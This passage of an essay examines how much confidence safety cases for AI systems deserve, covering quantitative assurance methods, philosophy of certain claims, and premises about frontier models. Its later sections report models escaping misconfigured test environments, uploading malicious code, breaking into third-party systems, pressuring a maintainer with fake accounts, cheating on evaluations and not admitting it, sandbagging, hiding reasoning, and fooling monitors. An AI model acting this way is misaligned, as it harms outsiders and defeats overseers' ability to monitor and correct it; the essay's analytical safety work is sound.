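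Graydon and Holloway applied another method to an example with 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that engineers had not dealt with it, the score for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, and the score fell to 0.08.

In a third method, reviewers judged whether different people had written and checked the list of hazards, whether records showed that they had attended the workshops, and whether there was information about their competence. Two engineers could earn full marks even if that information showed they were incompetent.

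There was little evidence for the methods. One method's inventors had tested it on 31 master's students, partly with the same data they had used to set it up. Another's had shown a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude only that nobody should release a critical system based on such a number until there is better evidence that the numbers can be trusted, not that probability theory is at fault.

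Practitioners seem to agree. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) observe that few people use these methods and nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable but 0.92 should not. A non-expert may also take 0.93 to mean that the system has a 7% chance of failing. Diemert and Weber propose that engineers instead use words such as "high", which their software represents as a range with blurred edges. But words can be misunderstood too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

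Another option is to use three numbers. In subjective logic, an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A reviewer who has seen no evidence about the agent would have values of 0, 0 and 1, while one who has seen strong evidence on both sides might have 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. A single credence of 0.5 would not distinguish between them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) extends this approach to a whole argument, but illustrates it with one simple example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate.

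### Six answers from three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts. They gave this up as a general method because it made confidence in the top claim very low for almost any argument, good or bad. In March 2026 Bloomfield and Rushby published a revised account of a new method, in which the calculation depends on why a claim has several supports. Their own example has three supporting claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

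| How the supporting claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All are needed, and each makes the next more likely | Multiply 0.9 by the raised confidences, 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.76 |
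| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Take the average | 0.85 |
| One covers every problem that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| They are independent checks for the same problems | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt is 150 times as large in the top row (0.45) as in the bottom row (0.003), although both rows use the same three confidences. Mistaking one relationship for another will therefore cause a far larger error than writing 0.85 instead of 0.8.

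One step in the method also looks wrong to me. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about some software, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that the two are independent. If that is 90%, the result is just under 90%. They take this to show that a second kind of evidence adds little when its independence is in doubt, but in their calculation it lowers confidence below the 95% from testing alone. The calculation repeats Lewis's mistake by leaving out the case where the side-claim is false. The tests still give 95% confidence in that case, and counting it brings the result to about 99%.

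Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, mainly because they calculate nothing until reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. Reviewers who had almost no confidence in a list of hazards would have rejected the argument before any calculation. This answers the extreme cases well, but it also means that the method relies mostly on the logical review. Bloomfield and Rushby say themselves that the numbers are secondary, and recommend using them to compare arguments and to decide where more effort would help.

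One of their examples shows how this can be useful even when the numbers are invented, as they admit theirs were. They modelled a program that had passed its tests and found that a faulty program would have passed a third of the time. The weak point was the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether a test result is correct. The argument had assumed that the oracle was good, and nobody had examined that premise until the exercise drew attention to it. When they required a specification that was easier to test against, the chance that a faulty program would pass fell to 13%.

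### An attempt on a frontier AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The claim was that if someone used the model for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, and staff would revise the safety case within five more days and switch the model off within another day. Quantifying confidence in this small part of the case, including its side-claims, required seven probabilities.

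With illustrative values, multiplication gave a confidence of 0.2, and the sum-of-doubts bound gave 0. The researchers then calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They thought this would be extremely hard to achieve for any component, and the fragment is only a small part of the whole case. They also noticed that a more thorough argument, with more of its assumptions written down, would receive a lower confidence value.

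The new method does not help here. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and found that multiplication is exactly right for it, because each step depends on the success of the one before. The answer is 22%, before allowing for doubt about the side-claim that the three steps are enough. Lewis's shortcut does little harm in this case, since staff who never notice an attack have no particular reason to switch the model off.

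Barrett and his colleagues had language models play a panel of experts so that outsiders could reproduce the resulting probabilities. Reproducibility is useful, but it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

The main difficulty is that the attacks are new, and a better source of estimates would not change that. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks. For the same reason, nobody can say how likely the monitoring is to miss one or how much damage a missed attack would do, so the residual doubt about the monitoring is very hard to assess. The researchers suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that an unforeseen attack does limited harm.

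## Whether a claim becomes certain only by saying less

Kaas and Habli grant that people can know some safety claims infallibly, but consider those claims trivial. Supporters of proof would disagree, since Anthropic's theorems cover every input shorter than 64 MB, and a program that never crashes is worth having. This is the first point on which the four views differ. If people can be certain only of uninformative claims, the company has to choose between premises it can be sure of and premises that help it decide whether to run its agent.

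### Reports of how things look

Philosophers argued about this long ago with examples from perception. A person who says "here is something red" implies, among other things, that it would look red in ordinary daylight, to other people, and again tomorrow. She could be wrong about all of this. She can retreat to "this looks red", which still suggests that it looks red to others, and then to "this looks red to me now". She is then predicting nothing, so it seems that no later event could prove her wrong.

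A. J. Ayer defended reports of this kind in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940). He argued that a judgement can be mistaken only because it goes beyond its evidence and connects the present experience with others. Someone who says "this is green" only to mark what he is now sensing makes no such connection, so he can lie or use the wrong word but cannot otherwise be mistaken.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin attacked this view in *Other Minds* (1946). He argued that to describe an experience is to classify it. Someone who says that something tastes of pineapple means that it is like what he has tasted before, so he relies on memory and recognition, and both can fail. He may be unable to place the taste, or he may not have savoured it closely enough to notice a sharpness that isn't quite right for pineapple. Similarly, many people can't be sure whether a thing looks magenta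 or mauve to them, and someone may realise only afterwards that what he felt was jealousy.

Ayer would have to call these verbal mistakes. Austin replies that the speaker has misled himself, not just his listeners, about what the experience was like. Falling back on "I think it looks mauve to me" doesn't help, because a man can know that he thinks so without knowing that it looks mauve, and sometimes he doesn't even know what he thinks.

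To avoid all correction, someone could insist that "green" refers only to the present moment. Partridge (1968), in *The Quest for the Immaculate Perception*, points out that the sentence then means only something like "that is that", which nobody can deny because it makes no claim.

Austin agreed that people can nearly always be certain if they settle for a rough enough description, such as "purplish" instead of "magenta". But he denied that only a special class of modest sentences can be certain. *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning* (Lawlor 2017) explains that in his later lectures, *Sense and Sensibilia*, Austin held that no kind of sentence is beyond retraction, but that a particular utterance may be incorrigible in its circumstances. If a pig is standing in plain view and someone has prodded it, "that's a pig" needs no more evidence. The logician Arthur Prior, in a review written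 in the early 1960s and first published in *A.N. Prior on Austin's Sense and Sensibilia* (van Hulst, Cresswell and Prior 2016), notes that for Austin "that's a pig" can be as secure as "it seems to me now as if I were seeing something pink", although it has far more content.

Ayer (1967), in *Has Austin refuted the sense-datum theory?*, answered that claims about physical objects always go beyond what the senses supply. Anyone who makes such a claim assumes that the object lasts, that people can touch it and that others can observe it too, and no finite list of experiences entails all that. Ayer is right about the logic, but Austin was asking whether anyone could in fact produce a reason to take the claim back. Austin thought that if a thoroughly examined goldfinch exploded or quoted Virginia Woolf, people would not know what to say, but they would not say that they had been wrong to call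 it a goldfinch.

The company cannot use this defence. Austin could be certain of "that's a goldfinch" because he took the claim to predict nothing, but "the agent will not delete production data without authorisation" is almost entirely a prediction. If the agent erases a customer table without authorisation, the claim will clearly have been false.

### What probability theory settles

Part of the trade-off is a theorem. Suppose that A entails B. Then B is true in every situation in which A is true, and perhaps in others as well:

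*P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A)*

If claim A entails claim B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Popper illustrates this in *Conjectures and Refutations* with a weather forecast. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than either half and is less likely to be true. If the halves are independent and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the whole forecast has a probability of 0.18. One simple measure of content is 1 minus the probability, which gives 0.7 and 0.4 for the halves and 0.82 for the whole.

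In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) likewise based their measures of a sentence's information on its logical probability, roughly its probability before any evidence comes in. The sentence "the agent will either delete the table or not" has a logical probability of 1, so it carries no information on these measures.

Popper concluded that scientists cannot be aiming at high probability, because they want theories with a lot of content. But a safety engineer needs a premise that has enough content to bear on the decision and is also probable enough for people to trust.

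The theorem ranks two claims only when one entails the other, so it does not show that a more certain claim always says less. "This coin will land heads on its next toss" has a probability of 0.5. "No coin that anyone drops in London today will fall upwards" is practically certain, even though it covers thousands of events rather than one. Before anyone had watched anything fall, the claim about London would have been much bolder than the claim about the toss, and in that sense it has more content, but experience has made it nearly certain.

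No evidence, however, can make a claim more probable than something it entails. Whatever physicists learn, the claim about today will never be more probable than the same claim about this morning. So when one claim entails another, the one that says more is never more certain. When neither entails the other, the one that says more only tends to be less certain, and good evidence can overcome that tendency.

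### What the evidence is and what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, which describes what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which describes what it means. "We reviewed the requirements" is a measured claim, and "the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour" is a useful one. Much of the content of a safety case enters in the step from measured claim to useful claim, and that step can be large. For example, engineers can measure how often a vision system identifies objects correctly, but they want to know whether the car that relies on it is safe.

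In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss Holloway's example of a boy who asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father can check that Tim has a licence and has never had an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby want him to cite a theory of how young men drive, written by people who know the accident statistics, before he concludes from these facts that Tim is a safe driver. Nobody could yet write a comparable theory for coding agents.

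A famous case from the Second World War shows how the step can go wrong. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes, and supplied the average number of bullet holes in planes that had come back from combat:

| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.80 |

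The fuselage had the most holes of the three named parts, but every plane in the table had survived, so this shows only that a plane can take heavy damage there and still come home. It doesn't show that armour on the fuselage would help more planes survive, which is the useful claim. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, realised that planes with badly damaged engines were missing from the table because they had crashed. He advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

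Wald's conclusion depends on the premise that enemy fire hit every part about equally. If it did, the engines should have had about as many holes per square foot as the rest of the plane, but they had nearly 40% fewer. If gunners had rarely hit engines, the low figure would have given his conclusion little support.

The company's logs could mislead it in the same way as the planes that came home. Suppose the test software writes a log entry only when a task finishes, and an unauthorised deletion makes the software crash. Tasks with such a deletion would then leave no entry, so the 10,000 clean entries would cover only tasks without one.

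Evidence can also support a claim without supporting everything the claim entails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone who draws a card and learns only that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1 in 2. Similarly, 10,000 clean tasks make it more probable that "the agent passed its tests and will behave well in use". This claim entails that the agent will behave well in use, but the tasks may support only the part about the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part of such a claim.

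### Six claims about the coding agent

Six claims lead from the company's evidence to its top claim, and each brings in a premise that the ones above it do not need:

| Claim | Premise it adds | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed weights match the tested weights | The engineer compared the right files | Her script compared the tested file with itself |
| The agent completed 10,000 logged tasks with no unauthorised deletion | The logs are complete, and the testers read them correctly | Tasks that crashed left no entry |
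| On such tasks, it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000 (95% confidence) | The tasks are independent samples of one kind of work | The testers made all 10,000 by varying 100 originals |
| Its failure rate is as low in deployment | Real tasks resemble test tasks, and the agent treats them alike | Employees give it longer jobs, or it recognises tests |
| Its failure rate stays as low under pressure or misuse | Nobody can find requests that make failure likely | An attacker finds one |
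| It is safe, because it will not delete production data without authorisation | Something stops the failures that remain | An employee runs a script that bypasses the gate |

If a reviewer reads each row as including all the rows above it, each claim entails the one before, so her confidence can only stay level or fall as she goes down the table. If she reads the rows separately, her confidence could rise. The agent might be safe even if the logs are worthless, so she could reasonably be more confident that the agent is safe than that the logs are complete.

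Even the claim that the weights match could be wrong. Two different files have only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of accidentally sharing a 256-bit fingerprint, but two file names on the engineer's computer may point to the same file, in which case she compared the file with itself. If a colleague raises this, she can claim only that the script printed "match", and then only that she seems to remember it printing "match". Each claim is less likely to be wrong than the one before, but the last is about her memory and no longer about the weights.

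The claim about the logs also depends on classification, much as Austin's examples of tastes and colours do, because someone has to decide what counts as a deletion. A tester who searches the logs for the database's DELETE command will miss a table that the agent emptied with TRUNCATE, or one in which it replaced every customer's name with a blank.

The figure of 3 in 10,000 comes from the chance that the agent completes 10,000 such tasks in a row. If it fails on a fraction *f* of them, that chance is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3 in 10,000. So either the failure rate is lower than that, or the testers have seen a result that had at most a one-in-20 chance of happening. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, because that probability also depends on how likely the reviewer thought the various rates were beforehand. The calculation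 treats the tasks as independent. If the testers made them by rewording 100 originals, and the agent responds to every version of an original in the same way, they have in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3 in 100.

The inference from test results to deployment is harder to support, and more tests of the same kind will not help. An employee may ask the agent to reorganise a database that has grown untidily for ten years, when the testers used only neat ones. Misuse makes the problem worse, because any failure rate depends on the mix of requests, and an attacker chooses his own. If one wording in a million makes the agent delete a table, ordinary users will rarely use it, but an attacker who discovers it can use it in every request, raising his failure rate to 100%.

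Even if the rate held under all these conditions, the agent would not be safe. At 1,000 tasks a day, 3 failures in 10,000 would mean an unauthorised deletion every three or four days. The company therefore needs something else to stop those failures, such as the gate in front of the database. Supporters of proof would rely on the gate from the start, whereas supporters of the other three views would accept claims about the agent's behaviour as premises if the evidence for them is good enough.

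The company can also limit its claim by promising a low failure rate only for the kinds of task it tested. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it makes nobody safer if employees still use the agent for everything else. Narrowing the claim does help if software blocks all other tasks, because the agent's work is then restricted too. But the argument then also assumes that the software can tell one kind of task from another.

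### Nearly certain claims that still matter

Some claims are nearly certain and still have large consequences. For example, a model that is not running cannot act, whatever anyone asks of it and whatever dispositions it has. This is nearly certain because it is close to a definition. The substantive claim is that a particular model is not running. That could be wrong, but an engineer can check it in a few minutes by looking at what the servers are doing, whereas nobody can check the model's dispositions so easily.

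Switching the agent off protects the company's data only if there is no second copy, such as one on a backup server that starts automatically when the first stops. It also doesn't stop what the agent has already set in motion, so a script it scheduled for midnight will still run. If there is no second copy, the company has almost complete protection against new actions by the agent while it stays off, but gets no work from it. Switching it off may even be dangerous if it was responsible for the nightly backups.

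An engineer can also prove that a program contains no instruction of a given kind. Suppose the agent can reach the database only through a small reporting tool, and the engineer proves that the tool's code contains no instruction to delete a file. On a simple processor, she might do this by checking each instruction. Nothing the agent types can then make the tool's own code delete a file, provided the code does not change or load more code as it runs. The proof must also account for how the processor reads the code. On x86 processors, instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can execute another that a simple scan would miss.

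A bigger gap is that the tool may pass text on to the database. The tool handles "DROP TABLE customers" as a string of 20 characters, but the database runs it as a command to delete the table. The engineer would do better to prove that the tool can send only read requests, which takes more work but protects the tables.

A proof that a neural network contains no delete instruction would be worthless as evidence of safety. The network's weights are numbers, so the claim is true of dangerous and harmless agents alike. The danger comes from the text the model produces and the software that acts on it.

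Kaas and Habli are therefore right that the infallible part of such a claim may be trivial, as it is with the model that is not running. But the whole claim can matter a great deal when the remaining premises are easy to check. A reviewer who knows that an agent can only read the database has learned almost nothing about the agent's dispositions, but she no longer needs to know whether it is disposed to send a delete command. The restriction also makes the agent less useful. If the company wants the agent to clear out old tables, the company has to allow some deletions, and then needs either a person to approve each one or a claim about how the agent behaves in use.

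## How premises about model behaviour and internals have held up

Developers and testers of frontier models already rely on many premises about their models and tests. In 2026, evidence emerged against four of the most common ones. It weakened some of these premises more than others and did not affect some weaker claims.

### That behaviour in tests shows behaviour in use

The company can infer safe deployment from 10,000 clean test tasks only if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work. The main threat to this assumption is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

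The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2 nearly always suspected a test, but not that its suspicion changed what it did. Suspicion makes the test results misleading only if the model is suspicious more often in tests than in real jobs, and acts differently when it is. If it also suspects a test in 90% of its real jobs, the 96% matters much less than if it suspects one in 5% of them. To judge the test results, a reviewer needs to know the rate in real jobs and how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

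Anthropic's own measure comes a little closer. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge model scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says very little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

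There is evidence that models can behave worse in tests than in production, although most people would guess the opposite. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the test is for partly explain the gap. For example, a model that thinks an exercise tests persistence may treat a warning as another obstacle to get past. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the company could use such tests to choose between two agents, but not to estimate how often the chosen one would delete a table.

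OpenAI also tries to make tests harder to recognise by having models continue real conversations. But another model has to simulate the software tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that the conversation is a test. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks unchanged scores in a new model are a sign of regression.

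Experiments at Anthropic also link harmful behaviour to a belief that nothing is real. Researchers there built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules. They counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious program or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The two newer models did it only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models do better. Training may have improved them, or they may notice that they are being evaluated.

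The premise can also fail because the tests leave out the situation that matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for giving up on impossible tasks, and another version without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. None of its tests had combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

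These are all undercutting defeaters, meaning that they weaken the inference from test results to behaviour in deployment. Claims about what a model did in a test still hold, and OpenAI's results suggest that rankings of models partly hold too. Failure rates measured in tests are much less reliable as estimates of rates in deployment. They may even be too high, if models misbehave mainly when they think a situation isn't real. That would be reassuring if models could reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

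### That the test environment is what the testers think it is

Testers often measure a model's hacking skill with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of text. Because the target machines are set up only for the test, testers usually switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from attacking anything. Safety then depends on the model being unable to reach anyone else's systems.

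In four incidents between January and July 2026, that premise was false. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no access to the internet, and the staff believed this. But the outside firm that built the exercises, Irregular, had misconfigured them, and there was a way out. Anthropic describes what happened next:

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What was true | What followed |
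|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was an elaborate simulation | It was the real internet | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software, and 15 outside machines ran it |
| An internal research model | It was in a sealed replica of the internet, and nearby machines were targets for other contestants | The machines belonged to unrelated organisations | It broke into one, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
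| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but part of the exercise | The company merely had nearly the same name as the fictional target | It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines were part of the exercise | They belonged to a third party | It took control of a machine and read one person's private information |

The consequences could have been worse. Anthropic thinks that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, although one firm's scanner leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's live database. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command for doing so from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

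This was an undermining defeater. The reasoning was sound, since a model that can reach only props can damage only props. Checking only the machine on which the model started might have missed the connection. The internal research model got out through its target machines, which had internet access, and Mythos 5 used credentials that it found during the exercise. An engineer would have needed to test every machine and account that the model could take over.

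The breaches also went unnoticed for a long time. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves.

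The review repeated the original mistake on a smaller scale by covering only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August the company found runs it had missed, including those involved in the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds, regardless of which tests it believed were exposed. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that the list is now complete, though Claude belongs to the same family as the models being investigated.

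An incident at AISI in the same month shows that testers can be right about a model's environment and still be wrong about how the model will behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The false premise in this case was that a model with internet access would keep to its task.

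AISI suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, and by October it could resume most of its work. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. That is plausible, and isolation is a premise that engineers can repair and check again, but as the AISI incident shows, it protects people only while the model stays isolated.

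### That the model lacks the ability to do severe harm covertly

A developer can argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, and so avoid making claims about what it is disposed to do. Google DeepMind did this in the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier. Its first premise is that severe harm by scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, and its second is that the model lacks at least one of them. The second premise can hold even if DeepMind is badly wrong about one ability, because lacking either is enough. But the first leaves no such room for error, because if a model could do severe harm without much stealth, its poor scores on stealth tests would no longer show that it is incapable of such harm.

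DeepMind based the first premise on its experience that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds that this argument is an intuitive analogy made in a short paragraph, whereas the reviewers had expected worked examples or case studies.

The six reviewers knew about system safety, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each first read the argument alone, so that no one's objections would influence the others. Then they mapped ways the model could do harm, checked every step of the reasoning and wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the bias of a developer writing its own safety case. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they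 began and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end.

The CrowdStrike outage was one of two counter-examples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The other came from Knight Capital, an American trading firm that deployed faulty code on 1 August 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. At each company, a single bad change got past the controls.

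Knight Capital is the weaker example. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which required losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's $460 million loss is less than half the financial threshold. CrowdStrike clearly qualifies, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

DeepMind could also object that both events were accidents, whereas its premise is about people who mean harm and have to hide it. But someone who sends out a single destructive update mainly needs access. He has to hide his intentions only until the update is live, and can say afterwards that it was a mistake. DeepMind would therefore have to show that its own controls would catch such a change, or that no single change at the company could do so much damage. The second claim would be hard to defend for a model with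 access to Android or Google Search, and the safety case does not make clear whether "internal deployment" extends that far across a company of about 185,000 people.

The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. An AI model can work faster than anyone can review its work, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.

CrowdStrike is a rebutting defeater for the claim about employees and an undermining defeater for the safety case that relies on it. The reviewers also found an undercutting defeater for the second premise. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), and a model that is good at stealth might also be good at sandbagging. DeepMind's test results held up under review, as did a weaker form of the claim about situational awareness, that it comes in degrees and matters for safety.

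Even an accurate claim that a model lacks an ability soon goes out of date, because some of the abilities in question make models more useful and developers are working to give them to the next one. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what observation would make it invalid. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. If it was only research, the flaw in the first premise did not put anyone at risk.

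### That a model's report of its own state is true

The traditional example of an incorrigible claim is "I have a headache", a report of the speaker's own state of mind. In the 1960s the Australian philosopher David Armstrong objected that the state and the speaker's awareness of it are separate. Richard Rorty suggested in 1970 that such reports are incorrigible only because people have no accepted way of overruling a sincere speaker, and that they might acquire one as brain science advances. A language model's reports about itself are not incorrigible, because the text is separate from the computation that produces it and researchers already have several ways of overruling them.

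In early experiments, models usually failed to report what was influencing them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

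The problem persists in later models. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models both identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not make up for the missing admissions, because some models wrote hardly anything at the step where they cheated.

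Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

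An argument that relies on what a model says it believes may have to be withdrawn, as happened with Anthropic's account of its test incidents. In July, the company first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had regularly written that the internet was a simulation. It withdrew this reading in September and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

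Mythos 5's judgement changed in three kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers took the responses the model had received from the systems it was using and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence at only three points, about 1% of the total.

The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, although more evidence that the internet was real had accumulated. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question was framed as a private note that no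 operator would read.

The third kind of experiment tested whether the stated belief affected what the model did. The researchers went back to the moment before it committed to the upload, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted area stayed at about 45%. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its apparent belief made some difference, but far less than one would expect from its reasoning.

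Other models gave contradictory answers. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to attack the real company, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) rebuilt their own incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

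Interpretability could in principle settle such questions, because it looks at a model's internal activity and doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic used two tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, turns a pattern of activity into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the paragraph indicated that the environment was real. The second tool measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. With it, Anthropic found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable sentences.

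Both results suggest that the model had a doubt it did not express, but neither is strong evidence. The first tool sometimes produces made-up content, and the 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool outputs "real" when a model correctly says "simulated". The tool also described several of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", which may only summarise what the model was openly writing. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. It still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most practice at interpreting them. That is understandable, but written reasoning also misled the company in July.

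A monitor can perform worse with a model's false reasoning than with no reasoning at all. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through its monitor for sabotage and extreme recklessness, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was doing.

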